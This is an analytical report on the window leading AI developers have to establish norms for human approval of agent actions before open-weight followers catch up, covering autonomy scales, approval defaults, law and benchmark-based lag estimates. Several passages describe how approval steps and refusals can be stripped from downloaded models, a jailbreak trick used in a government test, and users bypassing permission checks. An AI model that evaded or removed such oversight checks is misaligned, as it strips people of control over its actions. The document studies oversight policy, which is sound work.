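# How long leading AI developers have to set norms for human control before followers and open-weight models offer alternatives

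## Why the size of a lead matters for keeping humans in control

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. An *autonomy norm* is a shared rule or settled expectation about which decisions an agent may take without a person's approval. In December 2026 a few companies make the most capable agents and could in principle agree on such a norm. Other developers match them some months later, and several of these let anyone download their models. The *window* is the time between when the leading companies reach a capability and when users can get comparable capability from agents that don't follow the norm. A norm that needs three years to become established is unlikely to succeed if the window is six months, so the size of a lead matters to people who want to keep humans in control of what agents do.

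### Agents, harnesses and open weights

Researchers have never agreed on what an agent is. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that even the leading companies stress different things: OpenAI's definition emphasizes doing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's emphasizes a language model directing its own process and tool use. The software around the model matters more here. A language model by itself only produces text. Developers connect it to a *harness* ("scaffolding" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)), which gives it tools, memory and permissions. For example, the harness passes the model's output to a browser, returns the result to the model, and repeats until the task is done. The harness is also usually where a person approves actions, since a developer can build it so that a payment or a deletion waits until somebody clicks yes.

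Testers measure an AI agent's ability by its *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Newer models have longer time horizons.

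A model's weights are the numbers set during training. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers, sells access, and can cut off a customer or withdraw the model. With *open weights*, anyone can download, run and modify them, and the developer can never recall them. An open release need not include anything else. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Further training can remove the refusals that a developer built in. An approval step is even easier to remove, because whoever runs the model also chooses the harness and can leave the step out.

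### Who leads and who follows

The *frontier* is the highest level of capability any developer has reached at a given date, and the public frontier counts only models that outsiders can use. The *leading group* is the few developers at or near the frontier whose joint choices could set a norm. Its core is Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in the first week of November, and found OpenAI's models stronger in standardised tests than in users' preferences. A month later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Meta is a borderline case. Its Muse Wonder was fourth in late November on Arena, which ranks models by users' blind votes (IT之家, *AI大模型周榜*, 2026).

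A *follower* is a developer of open or closed models that reaches a level of capability after the leading group. The most prominent is Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) called it the first open-weight model to score so highly against the frontier. Other Chinese followers include Alibaba, Zhipu and Tencent. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) adds Xiaomi and DeepSeek. Amazon, which released its Ergo model on December 1, leads the American open-weight developers. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked only 29th on Arena, but it scored just 45 points below the top model. Under the usual Elo formula, voters would prefer the top model's answer to Kimi's about 56% of the time. That margin is narrow, but Arena measures users' preferences and is weak evidence of how well models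 handle long tasks.

A follower's distance from the leader can be measured in two ways that are easy to confuse. *Capability lag* is how long ago the leading models first reached the follower's current capability. Raschka puts it at about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the research group Epoch AI puts it at four months on average for the best open-weight models of 2026. *Catch-up time* is how long the follower would need to reach the leader if the leader stopped today. A follower with a lag of three months might need a year if it lacks computing power, or only weeks if it can rely on *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation takes less computing power than reaching the same ability independently.

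### What keeping a person in control involves

In the strictest arrangement, a person is "in the loop": the agent stops before an action and waits for approval. A person "on the loop" watches the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds batch review and oversight assisted by other AI systems. Because nobody can approve every action once agents execute long chains of them, it proposes requiring human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible the action is, and relaxing these requirements as an agent proves reliable. Singapore's official framework for agents, launched in January 2026, takes a similar approach. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), it recommends that organisations define which checkpoints need approval and allow for human fatigue and bias, and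 in its case studies the agent is not allowed to take the riskiest actions at all.

A company can sell a highly capable agent that still asks a person before acting. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that need not rise with capability. A norm on agent autonomy would make little sense if more capable agents had to be more autonomous.

Users, however, often prefer not to be asked for permission. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* collects Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, Claude Code. People approved 93% of the agent's permission requests, but that doesn't show how much the checks are worth. Users may have reviewed the requests carefully and found the agent reliable, or they may have grown bored and stopped reading. The figures for full automatic approval are more informative. New users turned it on in roughly 20% of sessions,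 and people with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Some of the demand for looser agents comes from the leaders' own customers, and one leader already meets it by offering automatic approval.

### The argument in five steps

The case for a limited window runs as follows.

1. Delegating more to AI saves time and money. This is an empirical claim.
2. A firm or state that keeps people in the loop bears a cost that its less careful competitors escape. This is also empirical, although most of what has appeared on it so far is forecast.
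3. A small leading group could agree to bear that cost together. This is an assumption about what companies are willing, and legally able, to do.
4. Followers can soon sell the same capability without the limit. Whether they reach the capability is an empirical question. That they will leave out the limit, and that customers will then move to them, are assumptions.
5. So the agreement has a limited time in which to take hold. This conclusion needs one more assumption, that an agreement which has taken hold before the rivals arrive will outlast their arrival.

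The claims about savings and the cost of oversight come from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human labour and thought. As AI becomes the more competitive option in one role after another, people could lose influence over all three without any sudden seizure of power. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, so that a company with strict human oversight falls behind and perhaps stops being viable. States face the same competitive pressure from other states, in defence and in economic development. The executive summary says: "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." Kulveit and colleagues do not specify how long "eventually"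 is. They reason from incentives and give no figure for the cost of oversight or for how long a careful firm could bear it, and an estimate of the window needs both. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the assumption, in this scenario and others like it, that technical progress will continue uninterrupted. A stall would ease the pressure to delegate ever more to AI, but it would also let followers catch up.

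Most of the evidence that delegating work to AI is worthwhile comes from software. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. By comparing tasks with freelance job postings, it estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% over that period. Users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. These figures come from the vendor and cover people who chose to keep using its product. The estimate also measures the value of the work people attempt, not the money saved after someone has checked and repaired the result. Still, people would not keep handing over larger jobs to a tool that wasted their time. There is much less evidence for most other kinds of office work.

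Suppose an agent can finish a job in two hours, but human oversight requires it to stop six times for approval, and the person takes ten minutes to answer each time. The job now takes three hours, and somebody has to stay within reach throughout. If the leading companies all agree to impose the same six stops, none of them loses customers to another because of them. But customers still wait the extra hour, so they still have a reason to turn to a *defector*, meaning a developer or deployer that offers agents without the norm's limits, whether or not it once accepted them.

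The leading developers may not be able to agree on norms for human control, but Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposes something close to such an agreement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants frontier companies in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. The White House accord of September 2026 is a sign of some support. His proposal concerns the pace of development, and the companies would have to negotiate separately over which actions an agent may take on its own.

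The record is fairly clear that followers arrive. In SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on a composite of four benchmarks in December 2024, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. It is harder to know whether followers will drop the limits. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) cites a US government test in which the testers made openly harmful requests and used a well-known trick for getting round a model's safeguards. A DeepSeek model went along with 94% of these requests, while the American models tested for comparison did so with only 8%. That is evidence of weaker safeguards against misuse, but it is little evidence about approval steps, which a follower's business customers may well want for reasons of their own.

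### Who should use a lead, and whether it lasts

Anthropic's paper is the best-known argument that the political systems in which people build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for developing and deploying it. It describes two versions of 2028. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China gets the capabilities of a 2028 model only in 2029 or 2030, and democracies have "critical breathing room" to set rules. In the second, Chinese developers are a few months behind, companies on both sides feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground. When the paper was written, Anthropic judged the American lead to be "at least several months", which is closer to the second scenario than to the first. Anthropic wants governments to create the longer lead through tighter export controls on chips and action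 against distillation. But that would be a lead of one country over another, and American companies could use it to compete among themselves just as easily as to reach any agreement.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how one company might influence the others. He asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those firms soon take an interest in it. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but admits that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. This is his own account, and he has an interest in its being true, but the mechanism is plausible. It also matters for timing, because firms can imitate each other in this way even when customers have alternatives. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, fairly asks on which capabilities a company leads, by how much and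 for how long, which general talk of leadership leaves unclear.

Others think any such power will be brief. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that competitors can and will replicate advanced AI, and cites as precedent the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years. It also reports that the gap between American and Chinese frontier models shrank from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three while export controls were tightening. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, believes that making the risk from superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the United States' lead allows, so an international agreement is probably necessary. An autonomy norm for today's agents may need much less time, so a lead too short for Lifland's purpose might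 still be long enough to establish one.

Another objection concerns who would use the lead. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but still objects to a handful of private companies deciding who may work at the frontier. He proposes a well-funded research commons and explicitly rejects openness at all costs. An open letter from Microsoft (2026) argues on commercial grounds that open weights sustain competition, which keeps the gains of AI from ending up in a few hands. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatory companies, with OpenAI joining later, and reads the letter as a response to talk of restricting open weights in Washington. Opinions on this issue match commercial interests suspiciously well. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of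 open-weight AI* (2026) observes that chip makers gain from having more models around, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI make their money by selling access to closed ones. That doesn't refute the objection, which is about whether a long window would be a good thing, and someone who holds it can accept every number in an estimate of the window's length.

### The questions an estimate must answer

Anyone estimating how long the window will last, or checking someone else's estimate, has to answer these questions in order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

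1. Which decisions does the norm reserve for a person, and what would count as an alternative to it?
2. How many months behind the leading group are the followers now?
3. Is the lag the same on long tasks that agents do without supervision?
4. Will the lag grow or shrink over the next few years?
5. When does a less restricted rival become a real alternative for the people who would use it?
6. How does the resulting window compare with the time a norm takes to settle?
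7. Does a settled norm survive once outsiders can ignore it?
8. Which measures would lengthen the window, and what would they cost?

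## Specifying the norm and what would count as an alternative to it

The norm "keep humans in control" is too vague for anyone to tell when it has taken hold or whether a rival product breaks it. Suppose someone asks Muse, Meta's personal agent, for a pair of shoes. The agent compares shops for two days, picks a pair and fills in the order, and the person presses "approve". One could say that the person was in control because no money was spent without their consent, or that they weren't because the agent made every decision but the last.

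A norm can be timed only if it specifies which actions it covers, who must approve them, whether approval comes before or after the action, and whom the rule binds. An alternative is any system of comparable capability that takes the same action without that approval, whether it comes from a follower or a leading company. If a leading company's agent has a menu option that switches approval off, a norm requiring approval for every action has had an alternative since the agent went on sale, so the window for setting that norm is zero.

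### A scale of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, names five levels after the role the user keeps. The table applies their definitions to products, most as they stood in late 2026. Dots are OpenAI's always-on personal agents, Work is an agent from the French developer Mistral, and Claude in Chrome is Anthropic's browser agent.

| Level | What the user does | Closest products or settings |
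|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Directs every action | A chat assistant that acts only on command |
| 2. Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent from 2025 |
| 3. Consultant | Supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads | Claude Code when it presents a plan for approval |
| 4. Approver | Gives the go-ahead in specified risky situations | Muse, Dots, Work |
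| 5. Observer | Watches, and can press an emergency stop | Claude in Chrome with approvals skipped; OpenAI's desktop app with full access |

The five levels do not describe every product setting exactly. Anthropic gives Claude in Chrome three modes. In manual mode, the agent leads but the user approves each action, a combination that none of the five levels describes. In automatic mode, the software reviews each action for safety and asks the user only when needed, which falls between levels 4 and 5. In the last mode, nothing checks the agent's actions. Because a drop-down menu can change the product's level, a norm has to name a setting rather than a product. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, goes further and asks what level is appropriate for each task and what verification would justify it.

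*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels for rating companies' in-house agents, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea vehicles remotely. It also cites the levels of driving automation as proof that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation. But the same level number can mean different things on different scales. Lassiter and Bent describe a scale by Morris and colleagues that names the AI's role, with the AI as a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3. Feng, McDonald and Zhang name the user's role instead, with the user as a "collaborator" at level 2 and a "consultant" at level 3. An estimate that mentions "level 3 agents" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the scale.

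Even with a norm of "no agent above level 4", it would be hard to say when an alternative had appeared, because at level 4 the user may set the conditions under which the agent asks, and a user who sets hardly any has something very close to level 5. A usable norm has to list the actions for which the agent must ask.

### Where a norm can sit

A developer, a customer or a legislature can impose an approval requirement, each at a different point of control. Some of these points disappear once anyone can download the weights.

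| Place | Who controls it | What happens when the weights are downloadable |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The developer | Weakens, because further training can remove the habit of asking |
| The harness's default permissions | Whoever builds the harness, and often the user through a menu | Disappears, because whoever runs the model chooses the harness |
| The provider's usage policy | The provider | Shrinks to a licence term, because the provider can no longer see the use or cut it off |
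| The customer's contract | The customer and the firms it deals with | Survives, because it binds the customer whatever model the customer runs |
| Law | Legislators and regulators | Survives on paper, but authorities have to find the person running the model |

OpenAI trained its ChatGPT agent in 2025 to ask before tasks with real-world consequences, such as purchases, and to refuse high-risk ones like banking, a spokesperson told Sherwood News. Trained behavior is stored in the weights, so an open model that had learned to ask would keep asking until somebody retrained it. Most people who download a model never retrain it, so training is the more durable of the two technical layers.

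Meta puts much of its control in the harness. In Muse, a separate system called Sentinel decides whether an action the model suggests goes ahead, gets blocked or goes to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). This works well while Meta runs the servers, because the model can't bypass a check that someone else operates.

Business customers can tighten or loosen the requirement. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that actions which change data need human approval by default, but that the agent's builder can configure this. OpenAI also says that administrators can choose an approval level for a whole workspace, from "always ask" to automatic approval of low-risk actions. A customer who changes vendor loses these settings because they are part of the vendor's product, whereas a hospital's promise to an insurer that a clinician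 will sign every prescription still applies under the new vendor.

Payment firms could also enforce a norm of human control, though the usual lists leave them out. Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) describes one of Link's payment routes, which uses a virtual card that works only for the purchase the user approved. Such a card would stop an unapproved payment by any agent, including one built on open weights, if the agent had no other way to pay. For purchases at least, a norm might last longer if banks and card networks enforce it than if AI developers do.

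### What leading products ask approval for

The consumer agents treat the obvious cases alike. Muse needs a separate approval for every purchase, even when the shopper has connected the store and saved a payment method. Permission to read email doesn't include permission to send it. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* adds that Muse completes "low-risk" tasks without asking. GeekRadar observes that a shopper can still approve a mistaken order, because the correct price for the wrong shoe size looks plausible.

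OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes agents "built to handle everything" and tells users they are always in control. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that each dot has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and asks before sensitive actions. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper Plus subscription. American Plus users also got Wallet, which completes purchases in ChatGPT with the user's approval, according to Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*.

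The general default for apps connected to ChatGPT is "Allow low-risk actions". OpenAI lists actions that may need extra review: sending messages, creating, editing or deleting files, changing access or security settings, buying things, and sharing sensitive personal information. This list is close to a draft norm, but because OpenAI says only that these actions "may" need review, it can still decide case by case. OpenAI also offers "Allow all actions" for some apps and accounts, and warns that it carries elevated risk.

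Coding agents have gone much further. Until August 2026, Claude Code required users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in a mode where a second AI system, called a classifier, reviews each action. The classifier tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks one, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. In late October Anthropic began making the same mode the default in most of its apps on those plans. OpenAI's desktop app is more conservative. By default, its agent asks before it uses the internet or leaves its workspace. According to OpenAI, automatic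 review and full access appear in the menu only after users enable them in the settings.

Anthropic defends the change with an experiment. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so careful engineers would probably refuse more often. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agent runs for hours without stopping. But the gap is too large for these objections to explain, and Anthropic found a difference in the same direction in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones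 contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

The change matters for timing because a leader made it. A norm that a person approves each action would have lost Anthropic, one of its main adherents, in August 2026, and no follower had to undercut the company for that to happen. Anthropic says that its customers wanted fewer interruptions and that its tests found the automated check safer. Mistral, a follower, has a stricter default, contrary to the usual picture of careful leaders and careless followers. In *Safety and approvals*, Mistral promises that Work will stop for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system.

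### How often people switch approval off

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced Claude Code users turn on full automatic approval more often than new ones. Manual approval was the default at the time, so these users had to change the setting themselves. By the middle of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point either bypassed them or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Automatic review is now the default, so most users never have to choose, and such figures no longer measure how many people reject human approval.

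Users can turn off approval and still oversee an agent. Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer ones, which suggests that many had stopped approving each step and started watching the work instead. What the agent asks about also matters. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single action. People evidently read plans, and a norm that requires a few decisions of that size would get more attention than one that requires approval of hundreds of single actions.

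The same research helps to estimate how often a norm on irreversible actions would make agents stop. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would stop four times. But almost half of the sample was software engineering, where most actions can be undone. An agent that answers a company's mail would have to stop at nearly every message it sends. The data also date from the winter of 2025–26, and a model that classifies actions one at a time can miss steps that are harmful only in combination.

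### What the law requires

The best-known legal duty of human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it automatically, override or disregard its output, and stop it. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority.

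None of this requires approval before each action. A level 5 agent with good logs and a stop button would meet part of Article 14. The duty also covers only uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure and policing. An agent that buys shoes or writes software usually falls outside it. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't extend to high-risk ones, so a bank in Paris that builds a credit-scoring agent on downloaded weights has the same duty as one that rents a closed model.

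The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An estimate that relies on Article 14 should allow for the later dates, by which time agents will have been on general sale for years.

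Chinese rules matter because many of the strongest followers are Chinese. Under ethical norms that a government expert committee issued in 2021, people should keep full decision-making power and be able to halt an AI system at any time, but the norms carry no penalties. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, are binding, but they predate today's agents and deal mostly with content. They also apply only to services offered to the public inside China. They do not cover a Chinese developer that publishes weights for use abroad, so even strict rules with this scope would leave the alternative available outside China.

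### Whether the leaders agree

In late November 2026 the heads of the leading companies argued in public about human control. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills based this on unnamed sources and on years of public remarks by Dario Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

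Amodei said it was absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he distinguished governing from doing tasks. He wrote that handing government to AI would be "a terrible idea", but he has mixed views on letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He accepted that some deployments may need to slow down so that people can adapt to losing jobs, and that there may need to be limits on how autonomously AI is used to build the next AI. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

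*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) suggests that the leaders in this quarrel may differ less in practice than in rhetoric. It reports that Altman had used the same words, "terrible idea", about a gradual handover of society's future. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing much in what they build. He has a point, but it also applies to his own company. All three men reject rule by AI, which no product on sale offers. In this exchange, none of them named an action that an agent must never take without a person involved.

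Their products are better evidence. Meta and OpenAI both require approval for purchases, and Google keeps paying a separate step from searching, as GeekRadar notes. The companies seem to have arrived at something like a settled expectation about consumer payments without negotiating it, since each has its own reasons to avoid refunds and angry customers. There is no such convergence in coding, where two leading companies ship different defaults.

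The leaders have said much more about the pace of development. By July 2026 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a detailed case for regulating the frontier, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls their prescriptions remarkably similar. In September Amodei proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. The White House accord followed that month. Meta is the most likely to stay out. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) recounts that Mark Zuckerberg argued in July for spreading powerful AI widely as a safeguard against control by a few, a day after Amodei had asked for mandatory testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation.

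### Three norms to time

The three norms below are specific enough to estimate a window for. No company has adopted any of them in these words.

1. The approval norm. As its provider ships it, an agent working for a customer does not make a payment, send a message to an outsider, delete data that has no backup, or change who can access an account until a person has seen that particular action and approved it. An automated check does not count as a person.
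2. The sign-off norm. Inside an AI laboratory, no AI system starts a training run above a stated size, changes the data or objective used to train a future model, or alters the software that monitors it until a named employee has approved that step in writing.
3. The pace norm. No developer uses a model to help build its successors if the model's time horizon is more than twice that of the best model outside evaluators have already tested, until those evaluators have had access to the new one for 90 days. The doubling and the 90 days are placeholders, but the norm needs some number in each place.

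The approval norm covers only defaults, so users may still turn off the approval prompts. A stricter version would forbid this, and Anthropic and OpenAI would both violate it today. The weaker version protects less but should be easier to sustain, because customers who dislike the prompts can change a setting instead of switching suppliers. An alternative to the norm is any agent of similar ability that does not stop for approval by default, including one that a customer builds from open weights. Claude Code in auto mode already counts as an alternative when it takes one of the listed actions with only the classifier's approval. The leaders would therefore have to restore the norm for coding, but only maintain it for consumer purchases.

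Customers have no part in the sign-off norm because they can't see whether a person approved the training of the model they rent, and they have little reason to care. The alternative to the norm is another laboratory that lets AI run the research and gets ahead, or catches up, as a result. Laboratories already face considerable pressure to do this. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September, although the norm restricts only decisions about what to train, not writing code. Outsiders would need inspectors or whistleblowers to know whether a company was following the norm, so a breach could go unnoticed for months.

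Under the pace norm, the leaders pause while others continue, so the relevant measure is how long followers take to catch up. Under the approval norm, it is the capability lag plus the time needed to turn a model into a product. A published lag is therefore the wrong figure to use for a pause, and it could be too long or too short. Even a follower that has been catching up quickly through distillation may stall once there is no stronger model to copy.

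## Measuring how many months followers are behind

The approval norm and the sign-off norm both depend on how soon someone outside the agreement has a comparable model, so estimating either window starts with measuring how far behind followers are today. The standard method is to take a follower's score on some test, find the first date on which a leading model scored at least as high, and count the time from that date to the follower's release. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) defines the gap as D − T, where D is the follower's release date and T is the earliest date on which a closed model had reached the same score.

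### A worked example

Raschka did this calculation on 3 December 2026 using the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index that day with a score of 368.

| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Amazon Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 337 | 323 |
| First closed model to reach that score | Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September | Claude Fable 5, on 9 June |
| Weights released | 4 November | 1 December |
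| Lag at release | 64 days | 175 days |
| Lag on 3 December | 93 days | 177 days |

From 1 September, it is 64 days to 4 November and 93 days to 3 December. Ergo came out four weeks after Kimi and was much further behind, so it didn't reduce the lag of open models as a group, which is always the lag of the best open model.

Leading models' scores rise in jumps, and a follower's score usually falls between those of two successive leading models. Raschka's rule measures the lag from the release of the later, higher-scoring model, which gives a shorter lag than measuring from the earlier one.

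### Why the lag at release is too short

A released model's score doesn't change, so the lag of open models grows by one day every day until a better open model comes out, and then it drops. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew by 29 days over 29 days in November. If the lag is L days at one release and the next better release comes G days later, the average lag over that period is L + G/2 days.

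Raschka found that Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous flagship, was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Moonshot planned to release them by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by British and American government testers. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed about 100 days later. If no better open model appeared in between, the lag grew from 95 days to 195 before K3.1 Pro cut it to 64. Over that period it averaged 145 days, about 50% more than at K3's release.

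The average lag is a better guide to the window than the lag at release, which measures only the shortest wait. On 4 November, open models caught up with everything that the leaders had achieved between late April and the beginning of September. Users who wanted an open model at the level of Fable 5.1 had waited 64 days, but those who wanted one slightly better than Kimi K3 had waited more than six months, because a closed model had reached that level in April.

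### How a composite index is built

No single test can measure the lag for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) observes that most tests saturate within years or even months. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, a follower seems to catch up because the leaders' scores have no room left to rise. Composite indices avoid this by combining many tests.

The simplest kind of index is a weighted average of test scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one, the Intelligence Index, which uses nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The company changes the tests as models improve. The index went through nine versions between January and November 2026, and four tests were removed in October alone. Scores from July and November are therefore not on the same scale unless someone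 reruns the older model. yaroslavvb applied one version to models of every date, but its tests were chosen for today's models, and models from 2023 all score so low on them that their order is mostly noise.

A more elaborate kind uses *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams. The idea is to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time, from nothing but the record of who answered what correctly. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats AI models as the students. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

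p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

When a model's capability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ), the model succeeds half the time. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about twelve times as high. On tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

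Models released years apart can be compared, as a lag calculation requires, even if they took different tests, provided that other models link those tests. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index works similarly, but adds a number for how sharply scores on each test rise with capability. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an item response estimate too. The zero point of such a scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI explains that only differences between scores on its index are meaningful.

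These indices still need difficult tests. The blogger datamager, who rebuilt Artificial Analysis's data with item response theory, recommends always keeping at least three tests whose difficulty is above the ability of frontier models, but counted only two. The single number also hides any unevenness in a model's abilities, which matters a good deal for Kimi K3.

### The estimates side by side

Published estimates put open or Chinese models about one to ten months behind the leading models. The estimates differ mostly because the studies were designed differently. The table includes *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), which measured one model on two indices, and a comparison of 17 benchmarks that separated public tests from private ones.

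| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Capabilities Index, averaged over score levels since January 2023 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same index, averaged over every day from January to late May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests, two of them held out | About 8 months |
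| 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Time between the first closed and the first open model to pass each score | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the day of its announcement | 1.2–1.6 months on the Intelligence Index, 4.4–5.3 on Epoch's |
| SemiAnalysis, August 2026 | Time for an open model to pass the first closed models of the "agentic era" | 4.8 and 6 months |
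| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index | 3.1 months |

Epoch AI's two figures, three months (its headline figure) and then four, are at most weak evidence that the lag grew. The four months lie well inside the earlier estimate's interval, and Epoch changed the calculation in between. In 2025 it measured the gap in time between the open and closed curves at each score level. In 2026 it calculated, for each day, how long ago the best closed model was one that the best open model could plausibly match. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These 8 points are unrelated to other people's estimates of an 8-month lag.

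"Plausibly equal" is a generous standard. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the estimated lag rose from four months to six. The standard can also change the result for a single model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, was 71 days behind at release by Raschka's date rule, but Epoch AI rated it on a par with the best closed model of the time, which implies no lag.

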